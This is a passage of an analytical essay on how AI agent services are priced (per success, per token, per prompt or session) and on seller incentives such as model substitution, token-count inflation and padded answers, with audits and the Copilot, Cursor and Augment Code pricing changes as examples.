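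At $6 per success, the seller makes $1.79 with the weaker model and $1.05 with the stronger one, so it switches to the weaker one. The success rate falls from 47% to 43%. The stronger model becomes more profitable only when the fee passes about $12.30. At that fee the customer would gain $4.90, compared with $6.40 from paying $4 and accepting the weaker model. A sensible customer therefore offers $4, even though the combined gain for both sides is then $7.36 rather than the $9.84 possible with the stronger model. One possible remedy, proposed in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), is to inspect some of the results.

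Charging by the token makes it more tempting for the seller to substitute the weaker model, a problem Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen described in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024). Suppose a customer pays $1.50 per million tokens and stops at 3.35 million, believing the seller is running the stronger model. If the seller has substituted the weaker one, the success rate is 41% instead of 65%, the customer's gain drops from $7.98 to $3.10, and the seller's profit rises from $1.67 to $4.35.

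*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known models and found signs that some of them substituted other models. A seller can also use a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tests ways to detect substitution, treats this as the hard case because the seller saves money while most responses still come from the advertised model.

The model with the lowest token price doesn't always save the seller money. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three Claude models but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $18.90 for Claude Opus 5 and $11.20 for Claude Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 succeeded 24% of the time and took a median of 301 turns, while Fable 5.1 succeeded 75% of the time and took a median of 73. A seller paid per success and buying tokens at those prices would choose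 Fable 5.1 even if the customer didn't ask for it.

To test whether trial and error could lead to the predicted choices, Sreenivas and Larson replaced the seller with a simple learning program. In each round, the program was assigned a random share of the result's value and chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets. It then earned that share of the accuracy on 16 questions, minus the cost of the budget. After 2,000 rounds, the share at which it switched to the more expensive model was typically within 10% to 15% of the prediction. A second program, which set the share, also came close to the predicted best offer.

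Both programs were designed only to maximise profit, so the experiment is weak evidence of how companies behave. Three larger language models, prompted to do the same job, chose the stronger model more often as the share rose, but they used too few tokens.

### Competition between sellers

In the worked job, a seller in control could stretch a token-priced run to 10.6 million tokens because the customer couldn't switch to another seller. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models a market where customers can switch. Each seller adds a fixed percentage to its costs and chooses how much computing to use, and customers compare quality with price. The seller with the best offer wins the customers, then increases the computing as far as it can while still beating the best rival's offer.

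Suppose the customer would gain $6 by giving the $20 job to the best rival. A seller that decides when to stop can then run to about 6.2 million tokens. If an equally good rival offered the same price and let the customer decide when to stop, the seller would have to stay close to 3.35 million. Competition therefore helps the customer most when the leading seller isn't far ahead of its rivals.

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated such a market with nine small models answering school mathematics questions. The models could generate several answers and submit the best one. The market settled on 16 answers per question when two would have been best, and lost 16% of the value it could have created. With three reasoning models, the loss was only 0.6%. Real sellers often cut their prices per token, but sellers in the simulation could not. Losses in real markets may therefore be smaller.

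The proposed remedy is an auction in which the winner receives the value of its result minus the gain that the second-best seller offered the customer. If the runner-up for the $20 job offered a gain of $8, the winner would receive $20 if it succeeded and pay $8 whether or not it did. It would run the agent for 4.16 million tokens and make $1.84, and the customer would keep $8. This is the full-value fee with an up-front payment to the customer, but a rival's offer sets the payment. The auction works only if someone can measure quality reliably, and sellers could undermine it by colluding.

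Customers also have to be able to judge what they bought. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran an experiment with 936 participants on markets where buyers know less than sellers. Competition drove down prices, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for doing too little. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few companies come to dominate AI, only the largest customers will have the bargaining power to negotiate payment by results.

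### Repeat custom

A seller that hopes for more business has a reason to care about the result even under a flat fee. Suppose a satisfied customer brings $10 in future profit and a dissatisfied one leaves. The $10 then replaces the fee in the formula, and the seller runs the agent for 2.77 million tokens, with a 60% success rate. If the seller also receives $6 per success, the run lengthens to 3.71 million tokens and the success rate rises to 67.5%. Earlier contracts for AI mostly treat each job in isolation, according to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a contract that accounts for reputation and the length of the relationship. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) tries to solve the difficulties that arise when customers have the right to leave at any time.

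Reputation had little influence on sellers in the experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. It may work better for agents when a failure is obvious within days, but a customer who discovers a fault a year later has probably already renewed the contract. Reputation can even make things worse. *Incentive Compatible Reimbursement Schemes for Physicians* (Emons, 2010) describes a model by Ely and Välimäki in which honest mechanics at first refuse necessary engine replacements to show that they don't replace every engine. A seller anxious to look frugal with tokens could likewise have its agent skip necessary steps.

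### Scarce computing capacity

The cost c in the formula depends on how busy the seller's computers are, so it often differs from the seller's electricity bill. Another million tokens cost almost nothing when computers are idle, but when they are full, the cost is whatever another customer would have paid for the same capacity.

If idle capacity brings c down to 25 cents per million tokens, a seller paid $6 per success will run the agent for 4.5 million tokens instead of 1.75 million. If heavy demand raises c to $3, the seller does best to refuse the job, although a run of about 2 million tokens would still be efficient. The same price can therefore buy a more thorough run at night than at midday. A seller who is instead paid per token and controls the run has reason to pad it when capacity is idle and to cut it short when other customers are waiting.

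Emons analyses this problem for doctors, who both diagnose patients and sell the treatment. Doctors with too few patients gain by treating healthy people, and those with too many may skip necessary treatment if another diagnosis pays better. He cites a study of 8,000 bills from Swiss general practitioners, in which doctors with enough patients charged significantly less per patient than those with time to spare.

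No set of fees in his model makes both kinds of doctor honest, but adding a quota does, because the insurer then pays for treatment only up to the share of patients who need it. An insurer can set this quota because it sees thousands of cases, while each patient sees only their own. A company that buys thousands of similar agent runs could likewise refuse to pay for average token use above the level it estimates from its own trials. A customer with a single long job can't do this, because one run gives no average to compare.

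### Jobs with a quality nobody measures

A fee of $20 per success also works only if the test for success covers everything the customer wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines cases where it doesn't, including that of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and time spent on speed leaves less for detail. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour on detail, so the builder puts all their effort into speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

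The reward for one task should be weaker when that task competes for attention with others that are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion and contracts for home renovation rarely do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a bonus for speed is less likely to reduce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through.

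The same reasoning applies to an agent paid for code that passes its tests. A higher fee pays for more tokens, but the agent doesn't have to use any of them to make the code readable.

The case for a fixed wage applies only partly to AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, because some work is agreeable. The company running an agent pays for every token, including the first, so under a flat fee it needs another reason to do the work, such as the hope of repeat business. A closer equivalent to a fixed wage is for the customer to buy a set amount of work, say 4 million tokens, and tell the agent how to divide it between passing the tests and keeping the code readable, so that the payment favours neither goal.

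Their other remedy is to separate the tasks, giving the measurable ones to a worker with strong incentives and the rest to a worker on a fixed wage. A software team could pay one agent per bug fixed and another per token to review and tidy the code. Both agents would have to read the same files, so the team would pay for some of the work twice.

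## Charging for tokens and running time

The main argument for charging by the token is that the price follows the cost, since an agent that reads and writes more uses more of the seller's computing capacity. Customers with small jobs then don't subsidise customers with large ones, and the seller has no reason to avoid hard jobs. Augment Code, which resells other companies' models inside its own coding agent, made this argument when it stopped counting messages and began charging for use.

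The customer can also stop at any point, keep whatever the agent has produced and owe nothing more. In the $20 job, a customer who controlled the run and paid $1.50 per million tokens came within 19 cents of the best possible combined gain. Paying for every token also gives customers a reason to describe the job clearly and to choose a cheaper model when one is good enough.

Both advantages weaken when nobody is watching. If an agent starts repeating itself without making progress at midnight and its owner doesn't check on it until eight, the right to stop it helps very little. The price follows the cost only if the token count is right and the job needed those tokens, which customers often can't check.

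### When a longer run pays the seller

A reseller earns money from each extra turn if it adds a percentage to the price it paid for tokens, but earns nothing if it charges only that price. Augment Code charges the model developer's public list price for tokens plus a 40% service fee, which pays for indexing the customer's code and running the agent's sessions. The table applies three kinds of pricing terms to the earlier example runs, assuming that the reseller pays list price.

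| | Fable 5.2, 50 turns | Fable 5.2, 100 turns | GPT-6 Astra, 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at list price | $2.85 | $6.52 | $16.91 |
| Reseller's gain with no fee | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reseller's gain with a fee of $2 per run | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Reseller's gain with a 40% fee | $1.14 | $2.61 | $6.76 |

Augment Code probably spends about as much on indexing the same code for a 50-turn run as for a 100-turn run, but its fee for the longer run is more than twice as high. It would also earn more than twice as much if the customer chose Astra over Fable 5.2. It would earn the most if caching were poor, since its fee on the uncached 100-turn run would be $38.88.

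Augment Code doesn't appear to be exploiting this. It caches text automatically and offers a routing option called Prism, which picks a model for each request and aims to cost 20% to 30% less than a top model. On a job with $10 of tokens, a 25% saving would cut the company's fee from $4 to $3. Presumably it expects to make up the difference by attracting customers.

A fixed fee removes the reseller's reason to lengthen a run, but neither a fixed fee nor resale at cost gives the reseller much reason to shorten one. The model developer still earns its margin on every token. A large customer negotiating a contract could reasonably ask for tokens at cost plus a fixed monthly fee.

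### Paying by the hour

Some sellers charge for running time as well as tokens. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour, measured to the millisecond. In its current example, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, this fee makes up 14% of the 58-cent bill. The fee made up 11% in the earlier example with Opus 5, so running time becomes a larger part of the bill as tokens get cheaper.

The fee is still too small to give Anthropic much reason to slow an agent down. Anthropic charges as much for 4,000 Opus 5.5 output tokens, a few pages of text, as for an hour of running time. For the average task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 94 minutes of running time would have added about 13 cents to $48.40 of tokens. Slow runs cost customers more through cache expiry than through the fee. In the earlier example, storing 200,000 tokens again cost $2.00, as much as 25 hours of running time.

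If the hourly rate were well above the seller's cost, the seller would earn more from slow computers and slow tools. Augment Code charges 19 cents an hour for computing and adds no service fee, although the rate itself may include a profit.

Rounding can affect the bill more than the rate does. Augment Code rounds each session up to the next five minutes, so twelve one-minute sessions cost as much as an hour, while one 12-minute session counts as 15 minutes. Anthropic's separate charge for running code also has a five-minute minimum. If a request includes files, the charge applies even when the model runs no code, because Anthropic loads the files in advance. The first 1,550 hours a month are free, so few customers will notice, but a harness that starts thousands of short sessions could accumulate hours of computing time that it never used.

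Anthropic also charges twice the token price for output from Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times faster. Any seller that charges extra for speed has some reason not to make its standard service too fast, at least until a rival speeds up its own standard service.

### The same text billed as more tokens

A customer can't tell from an answer how many tokens the model generated, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus". The model may generate two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. It could even report every letter as a token.

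Publishing the probability the model gave each token would make this harder. Models commonly choose each token from a shortlist of likely ones. A split that includes a token from outside the shortlist could not have come from the model, so the customer would have grounds to dispute the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case.

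This gives customers only limited protection, because a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest possible split. A simple procedure tested on a small Llama model added up to 11.2% to the token count when the shortlist was broad and 0.28% when it was narrow. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of running the procedure. It worked only at the high randomness settings people use for creative writing, so a provider would probably have less opportunity to use it on an agent writing code.

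The provider's motive disappears only if every split of a word costs the same. Any single letter can be a token, so "Damascus" must cost the same as its eight letters reported one by one. If the bill is the sum of individual token prices, each token's price must equal the sum of its characters' prices. If every character also has the same price, the provider must charge a fixed price per character.

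A seller that charges $40 per million output tokens, and whose tokens average four characters, could charge $10 per million characters instead. "Damascus" would then cost $0.00008, the current price of two tokens, no matter how many tokens the seller split it into.

If sellers charged per character, their profit would vary between responses because some text needs more tokens per character. In a test with a Llama model and a 20% profit margin, 92.4% of responses remained profitable, and the losses came mainly from languages other than English. Sellers would also have a new reason to design models that pack more text into each token. But charging per character doesn't stop sellers from making their models wordier, and customers can't count the characters in reasoning they never receive.

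Large providers have contracts and reputations to protect, and none of this research shows that any particular one misreports tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies have often broken contracts when the incentive was strong, and that many smaller providers have less of a reputation to lose. They also argue that competition can strengthen the motive to misreport. A provider that cuts its price per token by 20% and reports 25% more tokens earns the same from each job as an honest rival while looking cheaper. This would mislead customers who compare price lists, though not those who compare the cost of whole jobs.

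Researchers have tried to audit token counts from outside. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test that gathers evidence of misreporting response by response. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that dishonest providers could defeat this test and two audits of hidden reasoning tokens, because all three rely on evidence the provider supplies. The most money is at stake in hidden reasoning, since it can make up most of an agent's output.

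### Longer answers from the same model

A seller that counts tokens honestly can still raise the bill by making the model produce more of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways to do this covertly, at different stages between receiving a request and returning the answer. They ran four publicly downloadable models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Every method made the average answer more than ten times as long on every model, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.88 percentage points.

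An AI judge rated 98.5% of ordinary answers as natural, compared with 97% of answers lengthened by the two least conspicuous methods and 25% of those lengthened by the most aggressive method.

Applying the tenfold figure to agents would be a mistake, because an answer of a few tokens is much easier to lengthen tenfold than a 100-turn coding run. The largest increase was about 720-fold, and since no answer could exceed 4,096 tokens, the ordinary answers in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens.

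Even padding well short of tenfold can make a long run expensive, because the model rereads its earlier output at every later turn. In the 100-turn example with Fable 5.2, doubling the output from 500 to 1,000 tokens per turn raises the bill from $6.52 to $9.50. The extra output costs $2.00, and storing and rereading it costs another $0.98.

A seller whose computers are already full has little to gain from padding, since other customers would pay for the same capacity. It is unclear how many sellers are in that position. Fortune (2026) reported that companies were investing on the assumption that demand for computing was almost unlimited, while the price American businesses actually paid per token was falling fast. A shortage of capacity also does not prevent false token counts, because a seller can report extra tokens without generating them.

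Sellers also compete to use fewer tokens. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Google charges the same for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon but advertises Argon as using fewer tokens per turn. According to figures cited in Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, Claude Opus 4.5 needed 76% fewer tokens than a lower-priced Sonnet model to reach the same result, which made it 60% cheaper overall. This competition pushes sellers to save tokens only if customers measure what a job costs. It is probably strongest for well-known models that many people test, and weakest for small resellers.

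Chen and colleagues also designed an audit that customers can run themselves. It sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction to set out the reasoning step by step. An honest service gives a much longer answer the second time, but the difference is smaller if the provider has already lengthened the answers. The audit takes 20 questions, or 40 requests. On the four downloadable models, it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services on average, although the rate reached 7.3% for one model when the researchers added a harmless instruction to be helpful.

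Chen and colleagues then audited 15 third-party services advertising OpenAI models and flagged seven. A flag means that the service's answers grew less than expected in response to the extra request. Because outsiders can't see how the service works, a flag doesn't show that the provider lengthened the answers, let alone that it did so to raise the bill. The researchers acknowledge this and keep the services anonymous.

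The pattern of flags is another reason for caution. The audit flagged none of the four services advertising GPT-4o mini, an older model, but six of the eight advertising GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini. Dishonest resellers might prefer newer models, but it seems at least as likely that newer models respond differently to the request, since Chen and colleagues set the audit's thresholds using other models. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help settle which explanation is right. A service that passes may also report false token counts, which the audit can't detect.

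### Extra calls and cheaper models

An agent may make hundreds of calls through a broker, a company that forwards each request to one of several providers, and this creates more ways for a bill to be wrong. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who authorises at most two calls to one model, to draft and check a summary. The harness might make a third call. The broker might use a cheaper model and charge for the original, or it might count one receipt twice and leave out the other. Checking the receipts one at a time would not reveal this last error, because every receipt on the bill is genuine and the total adds up.

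Du and colleagues propose giving each call its own identifier and having the broker and the provider both sign a record when the provider accepts the call. An auditor can then check that every accepted call matches exactly one receipt. In tests with five models, the basic version added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, which hardly matters in a run that lasts for hours. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat. But the system needs the providers' cooperation, and it can't detect authorised calls that were unnecessary.

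In the $20 job, a seller paid by the token profited from substituting a cheaper model even though the run stayed the same length. The seller profits more if the weaker model needs more turns, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in *OpenRUA*, because the customer pays the stronger model's price for every turn.

Most evidence of actual substitution involves intermediaries. *Real Money, Fake Models* traced 17 unofficial resellers to 187 academic papers, so some published results may come from a different model than the one named. Chen and colleagues also cite an audit of commercial gateways (brokers) that found undisclosed substitution and billing discrepancies of up to 62.8%. That maximum doesn't show how common the problem is, but it's a good reason to check a broker's bills before sending it long jobs.

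### A higher bill at the same price

Bills can also rise through changes that a seller announces. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But it changed the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and disclosed that the same input would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The model also reasoned more at high effort settings, and Anthropic raised the default effort in Claude Code. On Anthropic's own coding test, the new model used tokens more efficiently overall, but the company advised customers to measure the effect on their own work.

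Several people measured the effect and got different results. Willison ran one set of standing instructions through both tokenizers and got 5,039 tokens with the old one and 7,335 with the new one, an increase of 46%. Jellyfish, which analyses the work of software teams, studied 17,000 people who switched to the new model in Claude Code. After adjusting for differences in their work, it estimated that the switch raised costs by 17% on average.

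The largest comparison came from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* examined over a million requests from customers who had switched to Opus 4.7. The new model produced 32% to 45% more tokens for a given amount of text. The cost of the same amount of text rose by 12% to 27% for prompts above 2,000 tokens, but fell slightly for shorter prompts because their answers were 62% shorter.

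Summerville attributes the gap between the rise in tokens and the rise in cost largely to caching, since 93% of the extra tokens in the longest prompts came from the cache. Caching can't fully explain the gap, because a tokenizer that adds a third to all text also adds a third to cached text. Caching therefore reduces the extra cost in dollars but not as a percentage. If nothing else changed, the cost of the 100-turn run would rise from $6.52 to about $8.70. Customers were probably also getting a larger share of their input from the cache after the switch, or sending different work.

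Anthropic now puts the increase at roughly 30% for Claude 4.7 and later models. Tokenizers also differ between companies, which makes their price lists hard to compare. Playcode, a coding-tool company, found that identical files produced 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens with Anthropic's newest tokenizer as with OpenAI's. Charging per character would make the lists comparable and prevent a new tokenizer from changing the bill for the same text.

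### Paying to check the work

Customers billed by the token also pay each time the agent checks its own work. Running the tests takes at least one more turn, and checks tend to come late in a run, when turns cost the most. In the 100-turn example, turn 10 costs 4.7 cents and turn 100 costs 8.3 cents.

Using a separate automated reviewer adds charges. GitHub now bills its Copilot coding assistant by the token, and it charges for a review in both tokens and minutes of computing time, according to its *How model pricing works*. GitHub chooses the reviewing model and doesn't disclose which one it used, so customers can't estimate the cost of a review from the price list.

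GitHub charges the tokens to the person who requests the review, or to the author of the code if a company policy triggers the review automatically. Employees whose managers watch individual spending therefore have a reason to request fewer reviews, even though a missed bug would harm the whole company.

Customers who would bear the cost of a fault themselves have a better reason to pay for checks, but a markup can still discourage them. Suppose one job in ten contains a fault that would cost $50 to repair later, and a review that uses $2 of tokens catches half of these faults. The review saves $2.50 in repairs on average, so it's worth buying at $2. A 40% service fee raises the price to $2.80, and a sensible customer would skip it.

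The seller has little direct reason to prevent faults, because it earns money from the turns that introduce a fault, the review that finds it and the turns that fix it. Customers can keep the cost of checking low by running their test suite outside the agent when the run ends, since test output uses no tokens until a model reads it.

### What to log and compare

Customers who run their own harness can keep a record that the seller doesn't control. The harness can give each call an identifier and save the text sent and received, the model, the effort setting and the usage figures returned.

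Customers who use the seller's harness have to rely on the seller's breakdown of the charges. Augment Code lists every request and divides its cost into tokens, service fee and computing time. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace see a single line on the Amazon bill and have to look up the details in Anthropic's console. Buyers would benefit from seeing a sample bill before signing a contract for long runs.

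Checking a provider's token counts requires an independent count, which can be quite crude. OpenRouter counts every four ordinary characters, and every emoji or accented letter, as one token. The ratio between this count and the provider's should stay about the same for similar text, so the two counts don't have to match. Summerville could measure the effect of the new Opus tokenizer because that ratio jumped from one model to the next. A customer could watch for such jumps by sending the same few files every week.

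| Change in the log | Possible cause | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| More billed tokens for the same text | New tokenizer or false count | Added tool descriptions or instructions |
| More visible text per job | Padding or a wordier model | Harder jobs or vaguer requests |
| More reasoning tokens per job | False count or unnecessary reasoning | Higher default effort |
| More failures with the same model name | Cheaper model | Harness update or harder jobs |
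| Invoice higher than the sum of logged calls | Duplicate or unauthorised calls | Subagents, retries or background tasks missing from the log |
| More billed hours for the same work | Slower service or rounding | Slow tests on the customer's side |

Because each change has an innocent explanation, customers should rerun a fixed set of trial jobs before accusing anyone. They should run each job several times, since ordinary variation between runs can hide a small overcharge. If anyone can download the model, customers can run it themselves and compare the token counts. For other models, the best check is usually to send the same jobs through a second seller of the same model and compare the full cost per successful job, including service fees and running time.

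## Charging by the prompt or session

A bill for prompts is easier to check than a bill for tokens, because customers can count the prompts they typed. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, charged most Copilot customers this way until June 2026, using a unit called the premium request. According to GitHub's documentation, each prompt a person sent counted as a request, but the steps the agent took by itself, such as tool calls, did not. The $10 monthly plan included 300 premium requests and the $39 plan 1,500, and further requests cost 4 cents each. Expensive models used several requests per prompt. In GitHub's June 2025 guide *About premium requests*, one question to the model GPT-4.5 counted as 50 requests, or $2.00 at 4 cents each.

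At first this rule didn't cover Copilot's coding agent, which works unattended on GitHub's computers. The day before billing began on June 18, 2025, the consultant Rob Bos explained in *GitHub Copilot Premium Requests* that every step the agent took would use one request. He hoped GitHub would at least let customers set a maximum. One team reported in a GitHub forum thread, *Copilot Agent has getting very expensive*, that an average session used about 70 requests, which would cost $2.80.

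On July 10, 2025, GitHub began charging one premium request per session, regardless of how complex the task was or how many files the agent changed. It told customers they could delegate up to 20 times as many tasks within the same allowance. For the team with the 70-request sessions, the price of a session would have dropped from $2.80 to 4 cents. Sending a comment to steer the agent during a session used another request, as did asking for changes afterwards, which started a new session.

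### One long session against ten short ones

Suppose a customer has a job that takes 100 turns, like the earlier example run. They can start it with one prompt and leave the agent alone, or they can divide it into ten sessions of 10 turns, correct the agent twice during each session and inspect the work afterward. The second way takes 30 premium requests, 10 to start the sessions and 20 for the corrections.

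| | One session of 100 turns | Ten sessions of 10 turns, two corrections in each |
|---|---|---|
| Premium requests | 1 | 30 |
| Price at 4 cents per request | $0.04 | $1.20 |
| Price with a model that counts 20 times | $0.80 | $24.00 |
| Cost of the tokens at Fable 5.2 list prices | $6.52 | $6.30 |

The tokens cost nearly the same either way, because the short sessions reread less old text but each has to store the starting context again. Yet the customer who supervises the agent pays 30 times as much as the one who leaves it alone.

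A charge of 4 cents probably stops few people from correcting an agent. A correction that saves one minute for a programmer who costs $60 an hour is worth a dollar. Customers with requests left in their allowance pay nothing extra, and they have no reason to save them because unused requests expire at the end of the month. The charge probably mattered most to people who were close to their limit or used models for which one request counted as many.

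Unattended work is priced at zero, which distorts choices more. In the $20 job, a customer who paid a flat fee and controlled the run never had a reason to stop it. Pricing by the session puts every customer in that position each time they start the agent. The only charge that grew with session length was for GitHub Actions, the computing service that runs the coding agent, and customers had a monthly allowance of free minutes for that.

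### What it costs to ask a question

Augment Code also charged by the message until October 2025. In *Augment Code’s pricing is changing on October 20, 2025*, its chief executive, McClernan (2025), argued that this was unfair to customers because the newest reasoning models often stop to ask clarifying questions, so customers used more messages even though they got a better result. His argument is sound, although he was defending a change that he admitted would raise some people's bills.

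For example, a customer might ask an agent to add Apple Pay to a shop's payment page without saying whether the old card form should stay. If the agent asks, the customer uses another message to reply, whereas if it guesses, the customer needs another message only when the guess is wrong. Guessing therefore never uses more messages than asking, and the work wasted on a wrong guess doesn't appear on the bill.

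The seller has the opposite incentive. Each question the agent asks brings in another billed message and postpones work the seller would have to pay for, so the seller could profit from an agent that asks too much. Not charging for replies to the agent's questions would remove both problems, but customers could then include new jobs in their replies without paying for them.

In unverified comments on the forum Hacker News in early 2026, some Copilot customers described telling their agents not to stop. The comments can't show how common this was. A programmer writing as NiloCK described preparing a detailed specification with other tools, then giving it to Copilot in a single prompt. NiloCK told the agent that it was "being billed per user request" and should go as far as possible. If the specification left a difficult decision open, the agent was to build several versions and list the choices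 at the end. NiloCK reported producing most of their larger pieces of code this way and never using up their 100 available prompts.

Smékal's experiment suggests that a full specification makes runs cheaper, and a price per prompt encourages customers to write one. But having the agent build three versions to avoid one question makes sense only when the extra work is free. The customer also sees the choice after the agent has built on it, whereas someone who checks the work at turn 20 can catch a mistake before the agent adds another 80 turns to it.

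### Subagents and other unbilled work

Messages can account for very little of an agent's cost. McClernan gave the prices of three sample jobs in the credits that replaced messages. At $60 for 130,000 credits, the smallest job cost 14 cents and the largest $1.97.

Tool calls used 93% of the credits in the smallest job and 98% in the largest. Each call in the largest job also cost almost three times as much as one in the smallest, as expected in a longer run.

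Subagents widened the gap. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion wrote that Copilot's subagents could work for days and produce tens of thousands of lines of code from one 12-cent prompt. Copilot's own summaries showed that this person had used hundreds of millions of tokens. Even if all of them were cached input at Fable 5.2's low rate, every hundred million would cost $20. Users also publicly reported ways to use expensive models for free, though at least one person who tried one said it failed.

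A seller can protect itself by limiting how much work one prompt buys. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, used to limit the number of tool calls per request. It removed those limits in June 2025, in the same changes that ended its request-based pricing, according to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. Cursor didn't give its reasons for the limits, but a seller that earns the same from 10 tool calls as from 200 has an obvious motive to stop the agent early. The customer then has to use another request to finish the job.

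### Why customers liked it

The best argument for charging by the prompt is that customers know the price in advance. When GitHub introduced its price per session, it promised that customers would know exactly how many premium requests a task would use before delegating it. Sellers that charge by the token can't promise anything similar, because the cost of the same job varies so much from run to run. Copilot customers who ran out of premium requests could also keep working with a basic model at no extra charge.

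Knowing the limit seems to have helped people stay within it. On Cursor's forum, one customer wrote that they had never come close to using up their 500 monthly requests. Under the new pricing, which they believed was unlimited, they carelessly sent the agent large amounts of context and kept telling it to try harder. They had almost used up their allowance before they noticed.

A flat price per prompt is predictable, but people with small jobs pay as much per prompt as people with large ones. In the forum thread *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent now uses one Premium Request per session*, a user complained that some code changes, such as spelling corrections in documentation, weren't worth a premium request to review. Charging by the prompt works best when most prompts need similar amounts of work, as they did when coding assistants mainly answered questions.

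### How three sellers gave it up

Cursor was the first of the three to switch. It had allowed 500 requests a month, with requests to Claude Sonnet models counting double. On June 16, 2025, it replaced that allowance with $20 of model use a month at the model developers' list prices. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quoted a company post explaining that most customers' costs had stayed fairly constant, but that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Willison suspected that Cursor was losing money on experienced users who had learned to get more tokens out of each request.

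For a typical customer, the new allowance was only slightly smaller. A forum user quoted Cursor's estimate that it covered about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, down from 250. The problem was that some customers expected the service to stop at the limit and were billed instead. In July, Cursor (2025) apologised for explaining the change badly and offered full refunds for unexpected charges between June 16 and July 4.

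On October 20, 2025, Augment Code stopped charging by the message and began charging credits that reflected the work done. McClernan wrote that one customer on the $250 plan had made 335 requests an hour, every hour, for 30 days, and was costing the company almost $15,000 a month. That is about 241,000 requests at roughly 6 cents each. No one could type prompts at that rate, so either software was sending them or McClernan was counting the agent's own calls to the model. The company later switched to token prices plus a 40% service fee.

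GitHub kept premium requests for another eight months. In April 2026 it paused new subscriptions for individuals and reported that a handful of requests now commonly cost it more than the customer's monthly fee. It blamed long sessions with several agents working in parallel. Two of the 100-turn example runs would cost GitHub more than the monthly fee on the $10 plan.

GitHub had also recently added weekly token limits, so customers could be restricted even if they had premium requests left. Customers who counted their prompts could no longer be sure how much work they would get.

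A week later, GitHub (2026) announced that it would charge for tokens from June 1. It said that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost a customer the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. Subscribers with annual plans kept premium requests until their plans expired, but GitHub raised the number of requests it charged for using each model. It also priced an automated code review at 13 requests, or 52 cents. Higher rates like these recover the cost of long runs but also make every steering comment more expensive.

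### Copilot bills after June 2026

Under the new scheme, one credit pays for one cent of model use. TechSpot reported in June that the $10 plan came with 1,500 credits, up from the 1,000 GitHub announced in April. At list prices, 1,500 credits cover two 100-turn runs with Fable 5.2. The old allowance covered 300 sessions, or 15 with a model whose sessions each counted as 20.

Early reports of individual bills varied widely. TechSpot cites one user who spent 94 credits on a simple Minesweeper game and another who spent 5,000 on a couple of code changes. The developer Henri Kinnunen used only 161 credits in a productive day by asking for small, deliberate changes. Other users planned to keep their conversations shorter or try cheaper models. People who post about their bills are more likely to have had an unexpectedly high one, so these figures are weak evidence about the average customer.

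The journalist David Ramel had one such shock on the first day of Copilot's usage-based billing, after spending hours trying to repair a faulty editing routine. Copilot projected a bill of $180 for the month if he continued at that pace, he wrote in Visual Studio Magazine's *Slammed by Copilot Usage-Based Billing on Day 1* (2026). When he asked Copilot how to spend less, it advised him to combine his requests into one prompt and reduce the back-and-forth. It also drafted standing instructions telling the agent not to ask exploratory questions unless it was blocked.

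Charging by the token can therefore discourage human direction too. In the example run with Fable 5.2, responding to a correction at turn 100 costs about 8 cents. But if the cached text expires before the customer replies, storing it again costs about $2.18, the price of 54 premium requests. Unlike charging by the prompt, charging by the token also makes customers pay when the agent continues in the wrong direction. Twenty wasted turns near the end of that run cost about $1.60, so a quick correction can easily save more than it costs.

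Total use of Copilot appears to have grown despite the complaints. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff that use had surged after the change and that June was the company's best month ever, according to IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026), a Chinese news report. He gave no figures. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that credit consumption from GitHub's agents had more than doubled, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). Millward doesn't give the starting point for that comparison.

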